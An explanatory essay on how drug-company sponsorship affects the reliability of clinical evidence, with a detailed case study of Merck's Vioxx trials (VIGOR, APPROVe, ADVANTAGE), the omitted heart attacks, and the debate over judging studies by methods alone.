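# Conflicts of interest and the reliability of evidence: how sponsors influence the reporting and synthesis of studies

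## What sponsor influence is and how it can lower reliability

Sponsor influence is the effect that a study's funder has on how researchers conduct it, report it and combine it with other work. Scholars have studied it most closely in medicine, where companies pay for much of the testing of their own drugs and devices. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites an estimate of $21.4 million for the median company-funded phase 3 trial, the large late-stage kind that usually precedes a drug's approval. Trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. Because trials are so expensive, regulators tend to decide on a new drug from a few large ones, and according to *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, a paper in the philosophy of medicine, normally all of these involve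 a conflict of interest. Company funding is not a fault in itself. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapity* notes that it may be the only funding available in some fields, and company laboratories have produced Nobel-winning work such as the blue LED.

### The basic terms

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a *conflict of interest* as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgements about a primary one. In research the primary interest is getting the right answer, and in medicine it is also the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. Rules concentrate on money because outsiders can measure it and because it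 is the main way a company can influence a doctor or scientist. A conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgement. A surgeon who owns shares in the maker of an implant has a conflict of interest as soon as she starts testing it, even if she tests it impeccably.

The *sponsor* is the party that pays for a study and stands to gain from its result, usually the maker of the product being studied. A charity that pays for a trial but has no stake in the result is a funder but not a sponsor in this sense. The *funding effect* is the tendency of studies funded by a product's maker to be more favourable to the product than other studies. *Randomised trials in context* describes this effect both in the results and in how authors word their conclusions. The term describes a pattern without specifying its cause, whereas "industry sponsorship bias", which some writers prefer, implies that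 something has gone wrong.

Doctors and regulators seldom act on one study. *Evidence synthesis* combines several studies into one judgement. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question using rules set in advance. In a meta-analysis, statisticians pool the results into a single estimate. The author of a narrative review chooses studies at her own discretion, and a guideline panel turns what is known into advice. All of these depend on the studies that go in. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, citing a count by Roseman and colleagues, reports that almost 70% of randomised trials in meta-analyses have a conflict of interest.

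### Randomised trials, relative risk and confidence intervals

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the treatment or to a *comparator*, which is the placebo, older drug or different dose they test it against. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in outcome suggests that the treatment caused it. Researchers usually add blinding, which keeps participants and staff from knowing who is getting what, so that their hopes cannot affect the results.

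Suppose 1,000 people take a new painkiller and 1,000 take an old one, and 20 people on the new drug have heart attacks compared with 10 on the old one. The *relative risk* (or risk ratio) is the rate in the first group divided by the rate in the second, here 2% over 1%, or 2.0. A value of 1 would mean no difference. But with only 30 heart attacks in total, the difference could be due to chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. Here it runs from roughly 0.94 to 4.25, so the data are compatible both with a drug that has no effect on heart attacks and with one that quadruples the risk. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 1.58 and 2.54, and the harm is hard to dispute. Serious side effects are often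 rare, so a trial big enough to show that a drug relieves pain can still be too small to show whether it is dangerous.

Researchers also use relative risks to measure the funding effect. SPIRIT 2025 cites a finding that company-funded studies were 34% more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.34, interval 1.19 to 1.51).

A confidence interval accounts only for random error. If something in the study biases the result in one direction, adding patients narrows the interval around the wrong number without removing the bias. *E-Synthesis* (2019), which sets out a statistical framework for judging whether a drug causes a side effect, warns that a reader who takes a large biased study at face value may end up more confident in a mistaken estimate than she would after reading a small one.

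### Reliability as a Bayes factor

A report is reliable to the extent that it would have come out differently had the truth been different. The Bayes factor puts a number on this:

Bayes factor = P(favourable report if the drug works) ÷ P(favourable report if the drug does not work)

To use the Bayes factor, a reader starts with her prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis before seeing the report. She converts it into odds (the probability for, divided by the probability against), multiplies by the Bayes factor, and converts the result back into a probability. A factor of 1 doesn't change her probability, because the report was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

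Suppose a trial yields a favourable report with probability 0.80 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does not. The Bayes factor for a favourable report is then 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. A reader who starts with a 0.20 probability that the drug works has prior odds of 0.25. A favourable report multiplies those odds by 16, giving odds of 4, or a probability of 0.80. Equivalently, if 20 of 100 such drugs work, trials of those 20 produce 16 favourable reports and trials of the other 80 produce 4, so 16 of the 20 favourable reports are true.

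If sponsor influence raises the chance of a favourable report on a useless drug from 0.05 to 0.25, and the chance for an effective drug stays at 0.80, the factor falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2. A favourable report then raises the same reader's probability that the drug works from 0.20 to only 0.44. Among the 100 drugs, there are still 16 true favourable reports, but there are now 20 false ones. The report is still some evidence that the drug works, but it no longer makes that more likely than not.

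Sponsor influence might also raise the true-positive rate, since a sponsor with money and skill may be better at detecting a real effect. The strength of a favourable result as evidence depends on the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider a sponsored study that always comes out favourable when the hypothesis is true, and ask how often it could also do so when the hypothesis is false and still provide evidence as strong as an ordinary study's. They answer 21%, but their formula uses a ratio of 95 to 20, whereas the error rates they describe in words (80% power and 5% false positives) give 80 to 5. With those rates, perfect sensitivity would make up for a rise in false positives from 5% to only 6.25%.

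In a study of side effects, a favourable report is one that finds no harm. The worry is that a sponsor makes such a report more likely even when the drug is dangerous. *E-Synthesis* gives the painkiller Vioxx as a dramatic example.

### Two routes to low reliability

On the methodological route, the fault lies in the study, and a competent reader with enough detail can in principle find it. The sample may be too small, the follow-up may be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, or blinding may have failed. The comparator may also be weak. For example, a new painkiller can look good if it is compared with too low a dose of the old one. Reviewers look for many of these faults with a *risk-of-bias assessment*, a structured check of features such as randomisation, blinding and missing data.

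The interests of whoever produced a report can be a reason to doubt it, even when no fault is visible. *E-Synthesis* models sponsorship bias as a separate variable from sample size, duration, blinding and randomisation, because vested interests can distort evidence "quite independently of the methodology adopted". *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* gives examples of what interests can affect even when the methods are sound, such as how researchers frame the question, what they actually do during the study, and whether they report all of it.

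A study can fail on the methodological route alone. *A scoping review on weight loss injections and eating disorders* covers case reports and observational studies whose authors declared no conflicts. Nobody need suspect their motives to see that a case report, which describes one or a few patients without a comparison group, says little about what a drug does in general. (Both randomised trials in the same review had company funding, mainly from Novo Nordisk, which makes such injections. The stronger designs came from the more interested source.)

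Paroxetine, an antidepressant from GlaxoSmithKline, is an example of failure on the source-based route alone. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, report that the company ran at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents and published one, which had mixed results on whether it worked. The others did not show that it worked and suggested a possible increase in suicidal behaviour or thoughts. A reader could not have learned from the published trial that the others existed, however carefully she checked its design.

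Selective publication can mislead readers even when no single trial is flawed. Suppose a sponsor runs five independent trials of a useless drug, each with the usual 0.05 chance of a favourable result, and publishes one favourable trial if it gets any. The chance that it has something to publish is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, close to the 0.25 in the example above. If the drug works, at least one of the five trials is almost certain to be favourable. The Bayes factor of the published report is therefore about 4.4, but a reader who thinks it was the only trial would use 16. If her prior probability that the drug works is 0.20, she will raise it to 0.80 when she should raise it only to 0.52.

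The boundary between the routes depends on which documents readers can obtain. McGauran and colleagues report that comparisons of published articles with the original protocols found that primary outcomes (the main measures by which a trial is judged) had been added, dropped or changed in about 40% to 60% of cases. A reader who has only the article has a general reason for suspicion but needs the protocol to identify the change. Access to documents also mattered in the assessment of reboxetine, another antidepressant. The German institute that assesses treatments for the health insurers knew of 16 trials with at least 4,600 patients but could analyse data on only about 1,600, because the manufacturer, Pfizer, refused to provide the rest. The institute concluded that it could not judge the drug's benefit or harm. After bad publicity, Pfizer supplied most of the study reports, and the institute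 changed its conclusion to "no benefit proven".

### Where a sponsor can act

Sponsors can influence evidence at every stage, from the choice of question to the interpretation of results. The choice of question can favour some topics over others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a sample of research projects with food-industry sponsors in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. In the design, the sponsor can pick the comparator, the dose and the kind of patient. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested the product against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. During the trial, someone has to decide how to code events, and whether a given chest pain counts as a heart attack can be a matter of judgement. *Conducting evaluations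 of evidence that are transparent* also lists this stage as open to influence. In the analysis, statisticians can count everyone who entered the trial or only those who kept to the treatment, and can try several calculations before settling on one. At publication, a company can release some studies, outcomes or analyses and withhold others because of what they show, which is called *selective reporting*. When trials are pooled, reviewers decide which ones to include and how strictly to judge them. Interpretation leaves room for *spin*, wording that makes results look better than the data warrant. McGauran and colleagues cite a comparison of 99 conclusions in US Food and Drug Administration reviews with the versions later published in journals, where 9 had changed, all in favour of the new drug.

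Sponsors commonly take part in most of these stages, and their involvement is often declared. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to state what the funder did. As a model, it reprints a statement that Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in a trial's design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing.

Sponsor influence does not require fraud. It ranges from choices anyone could defend to fabricated data. The National Academies committee points out that many research decisions have plausible reasons on each side, and that, according to social-science evidence, even small gifts may sway people without their knowing it. A researcher who thinks the lower comparator dose is safer, and whose employer would also prefer it, may not be able to tell which consideration decided the matter. If a dozen such choices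 favour the sponsor, a useless drug is more likely to get a favourable report.

### Three views of what to do about it

On the methods-only view, readers should judge a study by its design, conduct and reporting, and give the sponsor's name no weight of its own. On the discounting view, the sponsor's interest is evidence about how the report was produced, so it should change how much the study counts. On the independent-testing view, someone without a stake in the result should run the test, because adjusting the weight of a report afterwards is a poor substitute.

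## Vioxx: what the trials found and what was published

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 20 May 1999 and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022). The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co stands by Vioxx article after corrected analysis* puts its sales at $2.5 billion a year. Patients and their families sued, and their lawyers obtained memos, drafts and internal analyses from the company. Outsiders can therefore compare what Merck knew about its trials with what appeared in the journals, which is seldom possible for other drugs.

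### Why the drug might spare the stomach and harm the heart

Ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin belong to a family of painkillers known as NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs). They block cyclooxygenase, or COX, an enzyme with two main forms. COX-1 is active in most tissues all the time. In the stomach it helps protect the lining, and in platelets, the blood cells that form clots, it produces thromboxane, which makes them clump together. COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue, where it leads to pain and swelling. Because older NSAIDs block both forms, they relieve pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cite an estimate that these complications kill 16,500 Americans a year. Drug companies hoped that a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain just as well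 without harming the stomach.

But COX-2 also helps to produce prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and makes platelets less likely to clump. Older NSAIDs lower both thromboxane and prostacyclin, while COX-2 inhibitors lower only prostacyclin. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol warned in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001) that this could raise the risk of clots, and so of heart attacks and strokes.

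Suppose patients on a COX-2 inhibitor have more heart attacks than patients on an older NSAID. The new drug may be causing heart attacks, or the old one may be preventing them, as aspirin does. Researchers cannot tell which from a trial that compares the two drugs only with each other; they need a placebo group.

### VIGOR

In VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), investigators at 301 centres in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. There was no placebo group, and it would have been hard to justify leaving these patients without a painkiller for months. The rofecoxib dose was 50 mg a day, twice the maximum that the FDA had approved for long-term use. This did not obviously favour Merck, since a high dose makes side effects more likely to show. In its briefing for the FDA's outside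 advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck described the trial as a way to prove that the drug was safer for the stomach and to get its label changed.

Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach problems than those on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues counted confirmed ulcers, bleeds or similar events in 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen, a relative risk of 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well.

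The article reported heart attacks in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, but gave no counts. For stomach events, it gave the rofecoxib rate divided by the naproxen rate. For heart attacks, it reversed the ratio, reporting a relative risk of 0.2 (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7) and describing the result as a reduction with naproxen. Calculated the same way as for stomach events, the ratio shows that patients on rofecoxib had more than four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen.

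It also offered the reassurance that the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not statistically significant outside a small group of patients. This group, about 4% of the participants, had a medical history, such as an earlier heart attack, for which the FDA's criteria called for low-dose aspirin, but they were not taking it. They had 38% of the heart attacks. *After Vioxx*, a later article for doctors, recounts the investigators' theory that the drugs differed because naproxen had protected the heart by keeping platelets from clumping.

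The lack of a placebo group and the reversed ratio are methodological faults. A careful reader could have caught both from the article alone, by inverting the ratio and asking what evidence there was that naproxen protects against heart attacks, but it was easy to read the article without doing so. Kirchner, who summarized it in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, added an editor's note that said the choice between the drugs came down to economics and did not mention heart attacks.

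Merck had a lot at stake in how doctors and regulators received the trial. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that in the twelve months from August 2000 the company also launched an aggressive marketing campaign and applied to the FDA to extend the drug's approval to rheumatoid arthritis.

### Was naproxen protecting the heart?

The naproxen explanation was plausible. In laboratory tests that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, naproxen blocked 93% of platelet clumping, against 92% for low-dose aspirin, about 80% for ibuprofen and about 40% for diclofenac. Flurbiprofen, another NSAID, had cut heart attacks by 70% compared with placebo in a six-month trial.

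However, nobody had shown the same for naproxen. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, the FDA medical officer who reviewed VIGOR agreed that Merck's explanation could not be dismissed but found several lines of evidence that it was not the only one. For instance, naproxen's effect on platelets wears off quickly, whereas aspirin's is permanent.

The size of the effect also makes the naproxen explanation harder to accept. On the published data, naproxen would have to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to account for the whole difference between the groups. That estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 28% to 94%. A modest protective effect, plus some extra heart attacks in the rofecoxib group by chance, could have produced the same result.

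Mukherjee and colleagues learned more from what Merck had submitted to the FDA. Those files covered every serious event involving a clot, including strokes and unstable angina as well as heart attacks. Independent reviewers had confirmed such events in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues used placebo data from four aspirin trials. The yearly heart attack rate was 0.52% on placebo in those trials and 0.74% on rofecoxib in VIGOR. They acknowledged that this comparison is weak, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attack. They concluded that rofecoxib might well promote clots, but that they could not be sure without a further trial.

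### The three missing heart attacks

In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published VIGOR, formally warned in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article's authors had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The editors had known about the extra cases since 2001, when the FDA released updated data, but had assumed that they came too late for the article. Then they saw a memo dated 5 July 2000, subpoenaed by lawyers, which showed that at least two of the authors had known of the three cases at least two weeks before submitting their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000.

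The editors recalculated the results with and without the three cases:

| Patients and data | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no listed reason to take aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
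| Patients with no listed reason to take aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Rofecoxib looks worse than naproxen with or without the three patients, but omitting them strengthened the two arguments that made this finding seem harmless. All three were in the group with no listed reason to take aspirin, for whom the article's results had been reassuring. With them included, the interval for that group still just contains 1, so the difference could still have been described as not significant, but a threefold difference would have been less reassuring. Including them also makes the naproxen explanation harder to defend, because the smallest protective effect compatible with the interval rises from 28% to 40%.

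The three cases are missing from the article because the count of heart events stopped on 10 February 2000, while the count of stomach events went on into March. The article reports 56 stomach events on rofecoxib, a rate of 2.1 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person followed for one year), which implies about 2,670 patient-years. The heart attack count covered only about 2,315.

Merck said the cut-off had been specified in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had set it. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, said that journals did not normally print cut-off dates at the time and that the trial was about the stomach. The editors were not persuaded. They called the earlier date an untenable feature of the trial's design and reaffirmed their concern in February 2006. They seem right about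 the design, whoever chose the date and for whatever reason, because a trial that stops counting harms early leaves out any later ones while still counting benefits from the same weeks.

For readers of the article, this was a failure on the source-based route, because they could not have detected the missing cases without counts or cut-off dates. Readers of the FDA's files had more information. Mukherjee and colleagues evidently had all twenty heart attacks, since the rate they published in August 2001, 0.74% a year, matches twenty in 2,698 patient-years.

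### The Alzheimer's trials

If VIGOR's result came from naproxen protecting patients against heart attacks, rofecoxib should have looked no worse than a placebo. Merck had data on this from trials that tested whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In a 2005 briefing for the regulator's advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, the company cited those trials' interim results from September 2000 as evidence that the drug did not promote clots.

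In a 2008 review summarised by McGauran and colleagues, Psaty and Kronmal compared two published articles on the Alzheimer's trials with documents from the lawsuits. Both articles listed deaths but included no statistical test of them, and both concluded that rofecoxib was "well tolerated". In April 2001, however, Merck's own statisticians had pooled the two trials and found a significant increase in deaths from all causes, using an intention-to-treat analysis, which also counts people who stopped taking the drug. According to Psaty and Kronmal, Merck neither gave this analysis to the FDA nor published it in a timely fashion.

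The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. A drug could raise total mortality without causing more clots, and an excess of deaths from many causes can occur by chance. But an increase in deaths in a placebo-controlled trial is hard to reconcile with "well tolerated", and regulators needed this kind of information while they were evaluating VIGOR.

A careful reader could have caught part of this by comparing the numbers of deaths given in the articles. But she could not have known that the company had already done a pooled analysis, which was the obvious test, or that it had disliked or discounted the result and left it out.

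### ADVANTAGE and the question of who wrote the articles

ADVANTAGE compared rofecoxib with naproxen again, this time in people with osteoarthritis. *Gastrointestinal Tolerability and Effectiveness of Rofecoxib versus Naproxen*, by Lisse, Perlman and colleagues, reported the results in 2003. According to McHenry's *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (2010), the report omitted the deaths of some participants. Merck staff had argued among themselves about one of these deaths, that of a woman. When a reporter asked Jeffrey Lisse, the first author, about her in 2005, he replied, "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me." He said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first version of the article, and then sent it to him for editing.

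Two practices overlap here: *ghostwriting*, in which the person who drafts an article is not named as an author, and *guest authorship*, in which someone who contributed little, usually a senior academic, is. Both give readers the impression that an independent expert has examined the data and vouches for them. McHenry argues that in most cases the academic has seen only summaries that the company supplied. He reports that specialist firms charged $18,000 to $40,000 per manuscript, and that one survey identified 182 such firms in the United States in 2001. He also cites a 2008 study by Ross and colleagues of documents from the Vioxx lawsuits, which he says showed that Merck had manipulated data to play down safety problems in the trials. McHenry is a severe critic of the industry, and nobody knows how common ghostwriting is because the people involved try to hide it, but neither point affects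 Lisse's description of his own role.

Companies sometimes disclose their involvement in writing a paper. The VIGOR paper lists Merck employees among its authors and gives their affiliation, and two of the 14 members of the committee that oversaw the trial were Merck employees. Readers could take that into account, which they cannot do when a paper doesn't disclose that its first author was not in charge of the study.

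Researchers who examined Merck's internal documents concluded in 2008 that its marketing division had designed ADVANTAGE to get doctors into the habit of prescribing Vioxx. Critics call this a seeding trial. Such a trial can be randomised, blinded and correctly analysed, and it might pass a risk-of-bias assessment. The omitted deaths and the hidden purpose are both source-based failures, and readers could not have detected either from the published article.

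### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

The decisive placebo comparison came from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), in which Merck tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps from coming back. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report on 2,586 patients, about half taking 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and the rest a placebo. An external committee that did not know which treatment each patient received judged every suspected clot. It confirmed events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 9 in the placebo group, and 10 deaths in each. The trial stopped about two months early on the advice of the safety board and the steering committee, on the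 same day that Merck withdrew the drug.

Rofecoxib was harmful in APPROVe, a trial without any naproxen, so naproxen could not be the whole explanation. The trial did not rule out a heart benefit from naproxen.

Bresalier and colleagues added that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. If this was true, someone who had a heart attack after six months could not blame Vioxx, and NHPR's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reports that Merck used this argument to defend itself in court.

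The claim rested partly on how the curves looked after the fact and partly on a test of whether the relative risk stayed the same throughout the trial. Roughly, statisticians fit the equation

log(relative risk at time t) = a + b × f(t)

and test whether b differs from zero. If it does, the relative risk changes over time. According to the methods section, f(t) was the logarithm of time, but the calculation actually used time itself. On a logarithmic scale the step from month 1 to month 2 is as large as the step from month 18 to month 36. On an ordinary scale the later step is 18 times as large, so the later months have much more influence on the result. The published test gave a P value of 0.01, meaning that a change this marked would turn up only about once in a hundred trials if the relative risk were really constant. With the logarithm the P value was 0.07, which misses the usual threshold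 of 0.05. In June 2006 the journal printed a correction and removed the statements about 18 months.

With a P value of 0.07, the trial could not support an initial safe period, though it also did not prove that the risk began on the first day. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that one could not conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe.

The rule for counting events was also a problem, because the first analysis left out anything that happened more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. More patients stopped treatment early on rofecoxib (32%) than on placebo (25%), and 25 patients on rofecoxib stopped because of high blood pressure, compared with 7 on placebo. If the patients who stopped were also those most likely to have a heart attack, the analysis could have missed some of their heart attacks. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction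 on 2005 Vioxx Study* reports that Stephen Lagakos, a biostatistician, warned in the journal that the early departures might have biased the results. When the investigators later added events from after treatment, the risk seemed to rise within four to six months, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short-Term Heart Risk*.

Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008) published the final analysis, which included this longer follow-up, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio (a relative risk that takes account of timing) of 1.79. The ratio did not change much over time. The data were consistent with an early rise in risk that lasted for about a year after treatment ended, but the researchers cautioned, as quoted in MDedge's *Merck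 Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*, that the numbers were too small to say when the risk began. Merck paid for the trial and funded this analysis through a contract with the University of Wisconsin.

All the known faults in the 2005 article are methodological. A careful reader could have noticed the 14-day rule, the unequal drop-out and the article's description of the 18-month comparison as post hoc, meaning devised after seeing the data, but would have needed the data to find the mistake in the test. There is little sign of concealment. The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis* reports that the company found the error itself while reviewing the follow-up data and told the journal. The error had nonetheless helped Merck's case in court for more than a year.

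### How many people were harmed

No one knows how many people Vioxx harmed. The best-known estimate comes from a nested case-control study that Graham and colleagues published in 2005. This type of study compares the drugs used by people who had a heart attack with those used by similar people from the same population who did not. McHenry cites the study for up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Other accounts of it give 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease. The death figures call for particular caution.

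A national total like this depends on several uncertain inputs. The study was observational, so patients who received Vioxx may have differed from the others in ways that affected their risk of a heart attack. Converting a relative risk into a number of people also requires knowing how many took the drug, at what dose and for how long, and how many would have had a heart attack without it.

APPROVe gives a firmer estimate of the rate of extra events. The rofecoxib group had 1.50 events per 100 patient-years and the placebo group 0.78, which is about 7 extra events for every 1,000 people treated for a year. If the placebo rate is held fixed, the confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 extra events. With millions of users, even the lower figure implies thousands of extra events, but the range is too wide for a precise count.

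More than 27,000 lawsuits followed, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah et al., 2022). In November 2007 Merck agreed to settle for $4.85 billion without admitting that it was at fault or that the drug had caused the injuries.

### Merck's defence

Some of Merck's defence is strong. The naproxen explanation was still plausible in 2000 and 2001, and neither the FDA's reviewer nor Mukherjee and colleagues could rule it out. Merck also acted on it after VIGOR by telling investigators in its other trials to let patients take low-dose aspirin, which makes sense if the danger lay in going without a drug that protects the heart.

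Regulators also had much of the evidence. A response defending Merck against *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a critical article in the *British Medical Journal*, points out that the company presented the VIGOR events from after the cut-off at a public FDA hearing in February 2001. From April 2002, the drug's label included the VIGOR results, according to Pink Sheet. The same response accuses the critics of repeating opinions that plaintiffs' lawyers were paying them for. If so, the critics also had a conflict of interest, which is relevant to judging their choice of documents to quote but does not change the date on the July 2000 memo.

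Merck can also point out that it ran APPROVe, the trial that ended its own sales of Vioxx. El-Malah and colleagues describe the discovery of the heart risk in that trial as happenstance, which is a little unfair. Bresalier and colleagues say that the heart data were part of a planned safety assessment, and Merck had set up procedures in 1998 for independent committees to judge heart events in its rofecoxib trials. The trial also gave the drug to more than a thousand people for up to three years and compared them with a placebo group, which a company determined to avoid finding a risk would be unlikely to have done.

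The defence is weaker on what doctors could read. FDA files are public in principle, but most doctors learn about drugs from journals, which presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen. The defence also doesn't cover the Alzheimer's mortality analysis, if Psaty and Kronmal are right that the FDA did not receive it in time. Merck dismissed observational studies that pointed to harm and said that only randomised trials could settle the question, but El-Malah and colleagues note that nobody started one for that purpose. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, made a similar complaint about the whole class of drugs: researchers had pursued the evidence on the stomach more zealously than the signs of unexpected harm. A separate dispute is whether the existing trials, taken together, had already shown the danger before 2004. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004)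 tried to settle it by pooling them. Merck sold the drug for another four and a half years after VIGOR ended in March 2000.

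## The view that studies should be judged by their methods alone

Supporters of the methods-only view accept that sponsors have a stake in the result and that some have abused their position. But they argue that once a reader knows a study's methods, its sponsorship gives no further reason to doubt it.

Supporters of this view argue in part that companies are good at running trials. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, points out that experienced professionals usually run company trials, following detailed written procedures. He sees little evidence that these trials have flawed methods more often than others, or that fraud is more common in them. A reader who marks down every company trial may therefore end up trusting weaker evidence. This would happen with the review of weight loss injections, where the only randomised trials had company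 funding.

### Criticising the work and suspecting the author

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (1993) that judging work by its author's interests replaces criticism of the work with suspicion of the person. Researchers accused of failing to blind a trial can show that the blinding held, but they have no answer to the charge that a drug company paid them, because it is true however good the work is. The title refers to Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s, which ruined people for their associations.

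Rothman returned to the subject when *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began to require that academic statisticians analyse the data from company-sponsored studies. In *Extra scrutiny for industry funded trials*, Rothman and Evans (2005) imagined a journal that set extra requirements for authors from outside western Europe and North America because their papers supposedly contained more fraud and sloppy work. They thought such a rule would be unfair even if the claim were true, and that *JAMA*'s rule was unfair for the same reason.

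*JAMA*'s editors answered with examples of company misconduct. Rothman and Evans (2006), in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, agreed that there were many, but asked which were the fault of the company's statistician and which an academic statistician would have prevented. They added that academics also have biases and seldom face the scrutiny that companies get from regulators. The Vioxx documents partly support their argument. Merck's own statisticians found the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, and the failure was in what the company did with their analysis. But an academic with the same data and the freedom to publish might have told doctors about the excess deaths.

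The comparison with foreign authors is about what journals owe the people who submit papers. A reader deciding whether to take a drug doesn't owe its maker a presumption of innocence. An author's nationality also gives him no stake in whether a particular drug works, whereas a sponsor has one by definition.

Another difficulty with Rothman's principle is that it suits arguments better than trial reports. Rothman declared that he worked for a research organisation whose clients included drug companies. Rejecting his argument for that reason would be a mistake, because readers can check every step of it. They cannot check a trial report in the same way, because it is partly testimony about events they did not see, and a witness's interests are relevant to testimony.

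### Stossel and Rosenbaum on the costs of suspicion

Thomas Stossel of Harvard Medical School argued that the campaign against industry money was harmful. In a 2006 *Washington Post* article, discussed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Conflicts and Interests*, he and David Shaywitz credited many cures to the industry ties that critics called corrupting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conflicts of Interest in Science* mentions new hormones, cancer drugs and devices that repair heart damage. By this argument, when a scientist turns down a company to protect her reputation, patients may miss out on a treatment without anyone recording the loss.

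*JAMA*'s rule may have had a drawback of this kind. In *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) compared the journal's contents before and after the rule and found that it published fewer industry-funded studies afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether companies avoided the journal because the rule was an unfair burden or because they did not want their work checked.

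Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist, made the most prominent recent case for this view in three essays for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first, *Reconnecting the Dots*, Rosenbaum (2015) granted that some ties between doctors and companies may compromise scientific integrity, but said others had brought many benefits. She wanted the discussion to move from outrage to rational assessment. According to a summary in The New Republic, she thinks conflict-of-interest rules owe more to disgust, a feeling that money defiles medicine, than to reasoning. She also asks why people single out money, since scientists need publications to get jobs and no journal makes them disclose that. For example, Michael LaCour, a graduate student, won a post at Princeton with a paper in *Science* based on fabricated data.

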